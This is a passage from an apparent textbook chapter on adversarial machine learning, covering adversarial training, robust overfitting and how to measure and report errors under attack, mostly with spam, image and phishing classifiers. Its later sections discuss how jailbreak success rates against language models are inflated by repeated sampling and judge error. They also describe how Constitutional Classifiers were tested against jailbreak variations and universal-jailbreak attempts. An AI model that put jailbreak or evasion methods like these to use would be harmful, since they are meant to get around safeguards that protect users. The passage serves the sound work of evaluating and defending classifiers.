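For images, researchers usually solve a zero-sum version of the two-level problem, in which the adversary maximises the same loss that the learner minimises:

minimise over w: Σ max ℓ(f(x + δ), y), where the maximum is over all permitted changes δ

In adversarial training, the learner takes a small batch of pictures, alters them with projected gradient descent, adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the loss on the altered pictures, and moves on to the next batch. With a ten-step attack, each adjustment takes about eleven gradient computations, instead of one in ordinary training.

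Unlike RAD, this procedure doesn't keep its old attacks. Li and Vorobeychik point out that it therefore loses their guarantee, especially if the altered instances replace the originals. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022) give a different theoretical argument for it in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*. They prove that the leader-follower game has an equilibrium when the learner must choose a network of fixed structure. The equilibrium network is the one adversarial training is meant to find, and with a suitable loss it has the highest possible accuracy under attack for that structure. The theorem doesn't show that training will find it.

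Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, give a case in which it never does. Suppose a feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the adversary may shift it by up to 2. The learner begins with a positive weight on the feature, and training continues as follows:

- The adversary shifts the averages to −1 and +1. The learner retrains on this data and makes the weight negative.
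- The adversary starts again from the original data and replies to the negative weight by shifting the averages to +3 and −3. The learner makes the weight positive again.

The weight changes sign in every round, much as the learner's utility alternated in Dalvi and colleagues' long game. Balcan and colleagues prove that the whole classifier fails to settle if there are enough such features, if each is only weakly informative but together they are accurate, and if the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

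The game does have an equilibrium. If the adversary shifts each class by 1, both classes average 0 on the feature, and it no longer helps the learner separate them. The learner therefore gives the feature a weight of zero, and the adversary gains nothing by shifting it differently. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium leads to the same classifier, which ignores all features that the adversary can shift this far. For a linear classifier, the learner can find a robust solution directly by putting a formula for the worst shift into the loss, as Brückner and Scheffer did for their sender.

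These proofs concern linear classifiers that the learner retrains fully after each attack. Neural networks change only slightly between attacks, so they don't necessarily swing back and forth in the same way. But another round of training may not make the classifier more robust, as experiments with neural networks confirm.

### When more training makes the classifier weaker

Ordinary neural networks usually keep improving on test data, or at least don't get worse, even after fitting the training data almost perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training, the loss on altered test pictures rises after a certain point while the loss on altered training pictures keeps falling. They call this robust overfitting. The table shows the test error under attack at its lowest point during training and at the end. SVHN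 is a collection of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Pictures | Largest change per pixel | Lowest error under attack | Error under attack at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, error was lowest shortly after the learner first reduced the size of its parameter adjustments, halfway through training. Making this reduction more gradual smoothed the error curve but didn't prevent error from rising later. Larger networks overfitted as well. A learner can keep lowering its loss on attacked training pictures while the classifier becomes easier to attack on new ones, which is a practical reason not to rely on a bound like RAD's that concerns only training data.

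The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on large weights and several ways of varying the training pictures, but none of these alone did better than early stopping. Adding extra unlabelled pictures sometimes produced a more robust network than early stopping did, but the error varied widely from one stage of training to the next.

Rice and colleagues also conclude that early stopping could match the gains of virtually all the recent improvements to adversarial training. TRADES, a newer training method, had a reported error under attack of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement. Rice and colleagues got 43.2% from the older method just by stopping at the right time. When they ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%.

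They chose the stopping point with the lowest test error, as was done for the TRADES result. A learner should choose it using separate held-out pictures, because the lowest of many test errors is partly luck. The attack in these experiments was a ten-step search, so all the errors are lower bounds on the worst-case error.

### What the best image classifiers achieve

Researchers compare defended image classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. Accuracy has risen considerably since 2020. The CIFAR-10 classifier listed in *VanillaBench* has an error of 24.72% under AutoAttack, which is still high for a task with only ten classes but far below the 43.2% that Rice and colleagues measured with a weaker attack at the same limit of 8/255.

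Smaller networks do much worse. Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common small network, and changed only its activation function, which each unit applies to its input. With the standard function, the network's error was 14.77% on clean data and 48.63% under AutoAttack. Their best alternative lowered these to 12.76% and 45.21%. Chance may account for some of the gain, because they tried about fifty settings for each form of the new function, with one training run per setting, and reported the best.

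Error on clean data and error under attack both fell, although researchers generally expect a trade-off between them. Gao and colleagues prove a version of that trade-off. If the learner minimises a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss under attack, the best resulting network is at least as accurate on clean data as the best one from pure adversarial training, and at most as robust. But the theorem compares the best possible networks of a fixed structure, and Yu and colleagues changed the structure by changing the activation function. Training also may not reach the best network for either activation function, so both errors could fall without contradicting the theorem.

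Training against a larger budget tends to raise the clean error. When Melis and colleagues trained networks on altered CIFAR-10 pictures, raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 more than doubled the mistakes on unaltered ones. A classifier trained for the larger budget makes those extra mistakes whether or not it faces an adversary with that budget.

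## Calculating and reporting the error

At the end of the game, the evaluator knows each test instance's true class, the version the adversary sent and the label the classifier gave that version. Evaluators usually reduce this record to one or two numbers, and the same attack can look severe or negligible depending on which numbers they choose.

### Two error rates and a class share

The adversary can raise only the miss rate, which is the share of malicious instances that the classifier labels benign. The false alarm rate, the share of benign instances it labels malicious, stays the same because nobody alters the benign mail. If π is the share of test instances that are malicious, then

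error = π · miss rate + (1 − π) · false alarm rate

With a budget of 1, the toy filter's miss rate rises from 1/4 to 3/4, and its false alarm rate stays at 1/6. The combined error depends on how much of the mail is spam.

| Share of spam | Clean error | Transformed error | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (the ten emails) | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| 10% | 17.5% | 22.5% | 5 points |
| 1% | 16.75% | 17.25% | 0.5 points |

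The filter and the adversary are the same in every row. The error rises by π times the rise in the miss rate, so an evaluator can make any attack look harmless by testing on mostly legitimate mail, which makes π small.

When Dalvi and colleagues let their adversary add words, every spam email got past naive Bayes, yet the error on Ling-Spam was only 16.7%. A filter that never flagged anything would have had an error of 16.6%. In their second collection, 789 of the 1,431 emails were spam, so missing all the spam would have meant an error of at least 55%. The attacks did more damage there, and Dalvi and colleagues attributed this to the larger share of spam.

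Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, studied a system that checks people's faces and fingerprints, with a threshold at which it accepts 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors. They then simulated impostors with a perfect copy of one trait, an assumption they concede may be too pessimistic. The system accepted 10% of impostors who had copied a face and about 70% of those who had copied a fingerprint. If one attempt in a hundred came from an impostor, copied fingerprints would raise the combined error (the share of all attempts misclassified) only from 9.9% to 10.6%.

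The class share can also change which classifier has the lower error. The stricter toy filter from the previous section, with a constant of +1, misses no spam at a budget of 1 but flags half the legitimate mail. Its transformed error is lower than the original filter's only if more than about 31% of the mail is spam. Readers need the error rate for each class, not just the combined error, to calculate the error for their own mail or to count a false alarm as ten misses.

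Calculating the transformed error also requires assuming that every malicious sender adapts. In *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners*, Tong, Yu and colleagues (2018) drop this assumption for a learner that predicts a number instead of a class. They weight the error on altered data by β, the probability that an attacker has altered an instance, and the error on unaltered data by 1 − β. In predicting house prices, their robust method did at least as well as three ordinary methods except when β was 0. The same weighting works for the miss rate. If half the spammers adapt, the toy filter's miss rate is 1/2, halfway between 1/4 and 3/4.

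### Curves over a range of budgets

An evaluator rarely knows the adversary's real budget, so Biggio and colleagues repeat the test with larger and larger budgets and plot the results as a curve.

One spam experiment compared logistic regression with a linear support vector machine, each using 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words. The filters were trained on 10,000 emails and tested on the next 10,000 in chronological order. The adversary knew the filter's weights and could add or disguise a limited number of words. Each filter's score was the average share of spam it caught at false alarm rates between 0 and 10%, scaled so that a perfect filter scores 0.1.

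With no attack, all eight filters performed very similarly, so an ordinary test gave no reason to prefer any of them. As the adversary was allowed to change more words, their scores fell at very different rates, reaching zero at between 30 and 50 words. Logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best however many words the adversary could change.

The choice is harder when budget curves cross. A budget curve shows how many malicious instances an adversary can disguise successfully within each budget. Suppose filters C and D both catch the same four unaltered spams. The smallest disguises that get these spams past filter C take 1, 1, 6 and 6 words. Against filter D, each spam takes 3 words.

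| Budget | Spams that pass C | Spams that pass D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 1 or 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 3 to 5 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 6 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Filter D is better at budgets of 1 and 2, and filter C is better from 3 to 5. An evaluator who tested only one budget could honestly report either filter as more robust, depending on which budget they chose.

The ranking of real classifiers can also change with the budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked defended image classifiers with AutoAttack at budgets other than the standard ones. On CIFAR-10, 17 classifiers moved by at least five places with changes measured in the l2 norm. On ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two places with a limit on the change to each pixel. A move of two places may mean little if neighbouring classifiers are almost tied, but a move of five is harder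 to explain that way. Because rankings can depend on the budget, *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) recommends whole curves as the standard way to compare classifiers, though it acknowledges that they take a lot of computation.

Searching for the smallest successful change to each instance, instead of testing every budget separately, can save computation. Some attacks do this directly. For attacks that need a fixed limit, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range in which the smallest successful limit could lie. Sorting the smallest changes by size then gives the whole curve. The search may miss the smallest change, so the true error at any budget may be higher than the curve shows.

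Scionis and colleagues also propose a single score for ranking defences. At each budget, they measure how far a classifier falls short of the best result among the compared classifiers, and they add up these shortfalls over the whole range. This avoids choosing one budget arbitrarily, but the range must still be chosen. In the example, the shortfalls for budgets from 0 to 5 add up to 1 for filter C and 1.5 for filter D, so C would rank first, even though D is the better choice for a learner whose spammers will change at most two words.

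### Combining several attacks

Evaluators often run more than one attack and can combine the results in several ways. Suppose an evaluator uses each of three attacks to try to get five spam messages past a filter.

| Spam | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | passes | caught | caught | passes |
| 2 | passes | passes | caught | passes |
| 3 | caught | passes | caught | passes |
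| 4 | caught | caught | passes | passes |
| 5 | caught | caught | caught | caught |
| Miss rate | 40% | 40% | 20% | 80% |

The average miss rate over the three attacks is 33%, and the highest for any one attack is 40%. But if the evaluator counts a spam message as missed when at least one attack gets it past the classifier, the miss rate is 80%.

The last figure is the right one for an adversary who knows the classifier, because that adversary can try every attack on a message and send whichever version passes. The 40% figure applies to an adversary who must use the same attack on every message. The average applies to one who picks an attack at random, which no adversary has a reason to do. The average also falls whenever the evaluator adds a useless attack, which makes the filter seem more robust. For example, testing a fourth attack that never worked would lower the average to 25%.

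Counting an error whenever any attack succeeds takes more computation, and running every attack for equally long wastes much of it. Scionis and colleagues build their combinations step by step, each time giving more queries to whichever attack improves the result most per query. A query is one forward or backward pass through the classifier. Some attacks get only 100 or 200 of a possible 1,000 queries because they rarely find anything better after that. On 12 of 13 held-out classifiers, the combination for the l2 norm did at least as well as AutoAttack with 4,000 queries per picture, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566.

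### Attack success rate

The attack success rate usually leaves out malicious instances that the classifier missed before the attack. With M malicious instances in the test set, and FN and FN′ the numbers missed before and after,

attack success rate = (FN′ − FN) / (M − FN)

The transformed error also counts false alarms and divides by all n test instances, so the same attack on the ten emails gave 4/10 by this measure and 2/3 by the other.

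The attack success rate measures how well an attack works, but it can mislead someone choosing a classifier. Suppose one filter catches 90 of 100 spams, and an attack gets 45 of those 90 through. Another filter catches only 50, and the attack gets 20 of those 50 through. The attack success rate is 50% for the first filter and 40% for the second, but the first lets through 55 spams in total and the second lets through 70. The rate also ignores false alarms, so a filter that flags every email gets the best possible rate, 0%.

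In tests of language models, the term varies more in meaning. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that researchers usually count the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeded, but differ in how many attempts they allow per request. In one published comparison, a new jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. But the new jailbreak's rate was based on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the older one's on a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 98%.

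Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, using a setting that makes its responses more random. The model gave at least one harmful response to 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, though the two studies judged the responses differently. Much of the jailbreak's apparent strength may therefore have come from repetition. Spammers can resend messages too, so a success rate for spam should also be reported with the number of attempts.

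Mistakes in judging success can distort a comparison as well. If the true success rate is α, and the judge recognises a share t of real successes but also counts a share f of failures as successes, the measured rate will on average be

t·α + f·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. The measured success rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. If t is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes, and f is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes, then t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 would, for instance, give 46%, while t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 would give 60%. The researchers recommend checking the judge separately for each system and each attack.

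### Sampling error

A different sample of spam would have given a somewhat different miss rate. If the classifier missed a share p of m malicious instances, the margin at 95% confidence is roughly

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/m)

Dalvi and colleagues' naive Bayes filter missed 94 of 481 spams before the attack, or 19.5%, give or take about 3.5 percentage points. The margin depends on the number of spams, not the total of 2,893 emails, so a large test set with little spam still gives an imprecise miss rate. Halving the margin requires four times as much spam.

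The formula fails for very small counts. The same filter flagged 2 of 2,412 legitimate emails, and an exact calculation gives a range of about 0.01% to 0.3% for the true rate. Dalvi and colleagues' adversary-aware filter flagged none. Their explanation for the improvement is plausible, but a difference of two emails could easily be due to chance.

When two classifiers are tested on the same instances, the evaluator should look at the ones on which they disagree, because a difference smaller than each classifier's margin of error can still be significant. Suppose one misses 300 of 1,000 spams and the other misses 280, each with a margin of error of almost 3 percentage points. If the first alone missed 40 spams and the second alone missed 20, the difference is probably not due to chance, since two equally good classifiers would produce a split that uneven only about once in a hundred tests.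 If they had disagreed on 460 spams, with a split of 240 to 220, the same difference of 20 would be unremarkable.

These margins account only for the random choice of test instances. Retraining the classifier or restarting the attack from other random points can also change the measured error, and the evaluator can only find out by how much by repeating those steps. If the attack is weak, a larger test set gives a more precise estimate of the error that attack causes, but that error may still be far below the worst case.

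### Choosing on the attacked test set

A learner who adjusts the classifier after seeing the altered test data gets an extra move. After the attack with a budget of 1, three of the four spams score exactly 0 on the toy filter, which flags only scores above 0. If the learner lowers the threshold to −0.5, the filter catches all four spams and still raises only one false alarm. The error on the altered emails falls from 4/10 to 1/10.

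But the adversary changed those emails to pass the old threshold. If it can respond to the new one, the spammer whose message contains "winner" adds "meeting", and the spammer whose message contains "free" and "meeting" adds "report". Both messages now score −1 and pass, so the transformed error is 3/10. The new threshold is still an improvement, but a much smaller one than in the first test.

Even if a learner recomputes the attack for every candidate, the best of many results is partly luck. Suppose a learner tries 20 defences that all have a true miss rate of 50%, and tests each on its own sample of 1,000 attacked instances. The lowest of the 20 measured rates will be about 47% on average, so the defence with that rate will seem 3 points better than it is. The bias is smaller if all 20 are tested on the same instances, since their results then tend to rise and fall together. Picking the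 best training checkpoint introduces the same bias, and robust overfitting gives learners a strong reason to pick one.

The remedy is a third set of data, the validation set. The learner attacks every candidate on the validation set, chooses one, and only then runs the attack on the test set. Biggio and colleagues did part of this by tuning their support vector machines on the training emails alone. But they compared all eight filters on the test emails, so the best filter's curve may be slightly too good, though its lead was large.

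The adversary may choose its attacks freely on the test set, because it moves after the learner and is allowed the best attack it can find. An evaluator who tries 50 attacks and keeps every success therefore doesn't bias the result the way a learner does by trying 50 defences and keeping the best one.

### A different attack for the final test

A classifier trained against one attack may resist that attack and little else. Suppose the toy filter's learner trains against an adversary who only adds "report", and responds by giving that word a weight of 0. Against the same adversary, the error is then 2/10 at any budget, the same as with no attack. An adversary who adds "meeting" still causes an error of 4/10.

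Vassilev and colleagues make the general point that a defence has to work against unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones. A final test should therefore include at least one attack that searches differently from the one used in training. It should also include the training attack, since a success by any attack counts as an error.

The new attack in this test should follow the same rules as the training attack. If it can also make changes that those rules forbid, a higher error could mean either that the training attack searched badly or that the classifier can't handle the extra changes. An evaluator who wants to know about both should test them separately.

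### What to report

Vassilev and colleagues complain that results in this field are routinely impossible to compare, because papers don't share the same assumptions and methods. A reader can compare results, or at least see why they can't, if the evaluator reports:

- the rules of the game, including the permitted changes, their costs, the budgets and what the adversary knows
- the attacks, how long each one ran, how many attempts it had per instance, and how the evaluator combined the results
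- the miss rate and false alarm rate before and after the attack, with the number of instances in each class
- the results at several budgets
- the margin of error and, for an attack success rate, the denominator
- which data the learner used to choose the classifier, and how many candidates it tried

Vassilev and colleagues also want evaluators to measure a defence's properties together and plot them against each other. One defence is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The table compares three toy filters in this way at a budget of 1.

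| Filter | False alarm rate | Miss rate after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/6 | 3/4 |
| Stricter, with a constant of +1 | 3/6 | 0 |
| Reweighted: 3·free + winner − meeting | 1/6 | 1/4 |

The reweighted filter is clearly better than the original. Neither is clearly better or worse than the stricter filter, so a learner has to choose based on how much spam it receives and how harmful a false alarm is.

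The 2026 evaluation by Scionis and colleagues meets several items on the list. They state which four norms they use to measure changes and how many queries their attacks may make, and for each picture they keep the smallest successful change that any attack finds. They use whole curves, where the point at a budget of 0 is the clean accuracy. A separate false alarm rate would make no sense, because the attacks may alter pictures of every class. They also tested their combined attacks on classifiers that they hadn't used to build them, which avoids the bias from choosing on the test set. The combined attacks did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of these classifiers, but there were only 13. If the 13 were a random sample of defended classifiers, this result would be compatible with a true share between about 64% and nearly 100%.

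## What the measured error says about real adversaries

In almost all tests so far, the adversary has been a program. A deployed classifier faces people, who may search less well than the program or try things the program's rules don't allow, so the error they cause can be lower or higher than the measured error.

### How people edit spam to pass a filter

Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, tested how people evade a spam filter. They couldn't recruit enough spammers, so they hired 265 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant received a spam or phishing email and had 20 attempts to rewrite it so that it passed a filter but stayed close to the original. After every attempt, they learned whether the email had passed and, if so, how it scored for closeness. Each task paid between $1 and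 $5, depending on the participant's best score. The participants completed 482 tasks based on ten emails.

The filter was a naive Bayes classifier that checked for 500 words and was about 91% accurate on ordinary data. In some tasks, the researchers reversed 10% of its decisions at random. They measured closeness with either the distance cost or the substitution cost.

The filter caught 77% of the submissions without the random reversals and 82% with them. Participants got better at passing the filter as they went on, but there was little evidence that the emails that passed got any closer to the original. The simulated spammer in the three-step game looks for the smallest change that gets an email past the filter, whereas these participants mostly just learned to get past it.

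Participants also searched differently from Lowd and Meek's algorithm, which changes one or two words at a time. Not counting the reversals, they made nearly 48 edits per submission, and someone who changes that much at once can't easily tell which edit made the difference. After several failures in a row, they spent less time on the next attempt, which a program wouldn't do. Less than 3% of all edits were synonyms, while over 45% were changes of one or two letters, though some of these were probably accidental, since many words differ by only a letter or two. Li and Vorobeychik's substitution cost allows for both kinds of swap, but only respelling seems to have mattered much here.

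Ke and colleagues didn't compute the optimal successful version of each email, so their results don't show how far participants were from it. However, the volunteers Li and colleagues studied did much worse than computed attacks.

The effect of the random reversals was larger than the difference between the two percentages. If the participants had written equally good emails in both conditions, the reversals would have lowered the share caught from 77% to about 72%, since most reversals would have let through an email the filter had caught. The share was actually 82%, so the filter must have caught about 90% of the emails before the reversals. The noise evidently made it harder to learn how the filter classified emails. But this defence also blocks much more legitimate mail. If a filter flags 1% of legitimate mail, reversing a tenth of its decisions raises that to almost 11%.

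Emails were also harder to disguise when more of their words were on the filter's list. This supports Li and Vorobeychik's warning about dropping features. But there were only ten emails, so something else about them could explain the pattern.

These participants were amateurs with a few dollars at stake and only 20 attempts, so the experiment is better evidence about how people search than about how often a professional would succeed.

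### How attackers work in practice

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers outside the laboratory mostly use simple tactics and guesswork. In a talk on the paper, they describe looking through the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, and finding no incident that involved a computed attack on a classifier (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023).

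They then obtained data from a security company that runs a detector for phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that have been around for decades. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes some of these, such as blurred logos and patterned backgrounds.

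This sample provides little evidence about skilled attackers because it contained only pages the detector classified with low confidence. If an attacker had computed a change that made the detector classify a phishing page as legitimate with high confidence, no expert would have seen the page. The talk's answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Research on malicious software packages provides similar evidence. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes ways of disguising such packages that got past the leading detectors very effectively, and retrains detectors on disguised examples. The retraining improved detectors only slightly on packages collected in the wild, because real attackers made limited use of these disguises. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) takes the position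 in its title, especially for detectors that keep changing.

Apruzzese and colleagues attribute this to cost, because an attacker takes the cheapest route to the goal, which may not involve the classifier. They quote the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, who says the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable pattern, rather than computing the change.

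Evaluators usually measure the resources an attack requires by counting queries, which leaves out the attacker's labour. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences and found that only three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort.

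Evasion can also make an attack less convincing to its victims. Yuan and colleagues showed 470 people screenshots of websites and asked which were phishing. Half saw ordinary phishing pages and half saw phishing pages that had evaded a detector. Three of the four kinds of alteration made in the laboratory fooled people about as often as unaltered phishing, but the fourth, adding typing errors, made the pages easier to recognize. Participants also found real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector easier to spot than ordinary ones. The two sets of pages imitated different mixes of brands, which may explain part of the difference.

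The transformed error counts every phishing page that gets past the classifier, whether or not it fools anyone. Suppose evasion raises the share of phishing pages that reach users from 20% to 60%, but halves the share of users who are fooled by a page they see. The miss rate then triples, but the number of victims rises by only half.

### Why researchers measure the worst case anyway

The usual reply is that a defence shouldn't depend on attackers staying unskilled. Athalye and colleagues want defences to withstand future attacks as well as current ones, and Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out more capable attackers.

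Today's attackers may also guess because guessing works. They have no reason to learn optimisation when a phishing detector is already unsure about thousands of pages a month. If the learner installs a classifier that stops simple tricks, attackers will have more reason to use better methods, so the way people attack weak classifiers is poor evidence of how they would attack a strong one.

If a gradient search finds a version of a file that the classifier mislabels, an attacker might also find that version by trial and error, without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers such an attacker, who runs the same kind of search but picks the changes at random. According to *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, published attacks that use only queries have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but they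 work less well against commercial cloud services because of common mistakes in how researchers test them.

The reply is sound, but it only covers better searching within the rules. The worst-case error limits what any attacker, present or future, can do with the permitted changes. An attacker can also think of a new kind of page without getting better at searching. Most of the pages that confused the phishing detector were unlike its training data, and a test that makes small changes to known pages wouldn't have produced them.

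Preparing for the worst case can also make a classifier less accurate on unaltered data. Sec-SVM, the hardened Android classifier, missed three times as much unaltered malware as the ordinary one. A learner who expects mostly unskilled attackers may reasonably prefer the ordinary classifier, and Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. To decide, the learner needs to know the error against easy, familiar tricks as well as the worst-case error.

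### When the adversary comes back

The three-step game ends after one attack, but in deployment the learner retrains and the adversary attacks again. How much spam gets through over a year depends on how quickly each side responds to the other.

When the adversary has a budget of 1, the toy filter misses 1/4 of the spam before the adversary responds and 3/4 afterwards. Suppose spammers need ten days to find a new disguise after each update, and that every update brings the miss rate back to 1/4, which is generous to the filter.

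| Learner updates every | Days at 1/4 | Days at 3/4 | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 10 | 2 | 33% |
| 30 days | 10 | 20 | 58% |
| 90 days | 10 | 80 | 69% |

A one-round test gives 3/4 in every case. To predict the average, an evaluator also needs to know how long evasion takes, which a simulation that reports only the final error doesn't measure.

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, an annual contest, shows what one update can achieve. Before its 2022 anti-phishing track, the organisers retrained the eight detectors on the previous year's entries. Contestants then altered ten phishing pages and earned a point each time a page got past a detector, up to 80, as long as the page still looked the same to a visitor.

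Gao, Ampel and Samtani (2024), in *Evading Anti-Phishing Models*, describe how they came third. They first tried the approach of the 2021 winners, which had fooled every detector that year but now earned 20 points out of 80. They then developed a different approach, which scored 46. The update had therefore stopped most of the old attack, but a small team found a new one within a few weeks. The organisers had also changed which features the detectors used, so retraining may not fully explain the old attack's low score.

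### Robustness to changes the learner didn't expect

In the contest, robustness to one kind of change carried over only partly to another, as it did for the PDF detectors retrained on EvadeML's files.

The most encouraging evidence comes from language models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence developed at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One classifier checks what the user sends and another checks what the model writes, and either can block the exchange. The tested versions screen for help with weapons of mass destruction. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, which they call a constitution, and had a language model generate training examples from it. They then translated the examples, paraphrased them and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, among other changes.

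In one test, the researchers used thousands of jailbreak attempts built from kinds of variation that they had left out of training. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to under 5%. Classifiers trained on more kinds of variation generally did better, so robustness can carry over to unfamiliar changes if the learner has trained on a wide enough range of others. But the researchers had prepared the attempts in advance, and although some targeted systems guarded by classifiers, nobody adjusted an attempt after seeing it fail.

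### More than one classifier

Real attackers often face several classifiers, and the effect depends on how these are arranged. When Gao, Ampel and Samtani tried the previous year's approach, all ten pages got past two of the eight detectors and none got past the other six. This one result supports three very different success rates:

- If eight email providers each used one of the detectors and had equally many customers, the phisher would reach 25% of the customers.
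- If the phisher could find out which provider used which detector and write only to customers of the two weak ones, every page would get through.
- If one provider ran all eight detectors and blocked any page that at least one of them flagged, nothing would get through.

The last arrangement resembles how large companies work. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences as layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers stop attacks that rely on sending many requests, and few events reach the deep-learning classifier at the bottom. An attacker has to get past every layer, and the response may come late, so it is hard to tell which change caused it. Testing the bottom classifier alone, with unlimited immediate answers, would overstate how easily an attacker could get spam onto the site.

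Combining classifiers helps less if the same transformation evades all of them. Filters A and B from the coin-tossing example each have a transformed error of 4/10 at a budget of 1. If the learner runs both and flags an email when either one does, the spam that contains only "free" no longer gets through with one added word, and the error falls to 3/10. At a budget of 2, the spammer adds both innocent words and the error rises back to 4/10.

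An attack may also affect a second component differently from the classifier. Malware changes over time, so some operators add a detector that warns them when new files no longer resemble the training data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) shows that attacks designed for a malware classifier work differently against such detectors. An evaluator therefore can't infer the combined system's error by testing only the classifier.

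When the learners are separate organisations, each one's choice also affects the others. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (Tong, Yu and colleagues) models several learners who each commit to a predictor before a single attacker responds to all of them. An email provider with an unusual filter may see few attacks because spammers write to evade the filters of its larger competitors. Its low error on real mail would then be due more to its small market share than to the quality of its filter.

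### When the people classified may be honest

Banks and universities also classify people who know something about the rules and respond to them. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) describe this in *Strategic Classification* as a game with the same order of moves. The learner publishes a classifier f, and a person with data x then chooses the altered data x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x′, x)

where f(x′) is the benefit of the decision and c is the cost of the change. The learner wants the decision on x′ to match the true label of x. Keeping the original label makes sense if the change only affects appearances. For example, the number of books in a home may predict how well a child does at school, but a family that buys books nobody reads doesn't produce a better student.

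In the spam game, only malicious senders alter their data. In lending, applicants who would repay a loan want it as much as those who wouldn't, so both groups may change their data, and the false alarm rate is no longer fixed. When a bank tightens its limit to guard against manipulation, honest applicants above the new limit must either do more to get below it or lose the loan.

A change may also alter the true label. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose debts are below 30% of their income. Of ten applicants, four are below the limit, and all would repay. Of the six above it, D and E would repay, while A, B, C and F would not. The bank wrongly refuses D and E, so its error is 2/10. It then publishes the limit, and four of the six applicants above the limit get below it.

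| Applicant | Would have repaid | How they got below the limit | Would repay now | Mistake under the old label | Mistake in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | took a second job and paid off debt | yes | yes | no |
| B | no | sold a car and paid off debt | yes | yes | no |
| C | no | moved debt to an account the bank can't see | no | yes | yes |
| D | yes | borrowed from a hidden lender at high interest | no | no | yes |

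The bank now lends to all four, and still refuses E and F, who changed nothing. An evaluator who keeps the old labels counts A, B, C and E as mistakes, for an error of 4/10. The bank's actual mistakes are C, D and E, so the true error is 3/10. If only A and B had responded, the error under the old labels would again have been 4/10, but the true error would have stayed at 2/10, and the published limit would have helped two people out of debt.

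An evaluator can't correct this from old records. The bank has to lend under the new rule and wait to see who repays, and it never learns whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Spam evaluators avoid the problem by permitting only changes that leave the message malicious, which is another reason to state the permitted changes precisely.

### Paying people to attack a fixed classifier

A live test keeps the three steps of the game but has people carry out the second step. The phishing contest was one such test. Its points depended only on evasion, so a detector that flagged every page would have been unbeatable. This kind of test also needs to measure the detector's false alarm rate.

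Anthropic has tested several versions of its classifiers in this way and reports how often they block ordinary requests. The testers try to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that makes the model answer nearly all of a set of forbidden questions in detail. Sharma and colleagues chose this target because someone without training would need reliable help with many steps to build a weapon.

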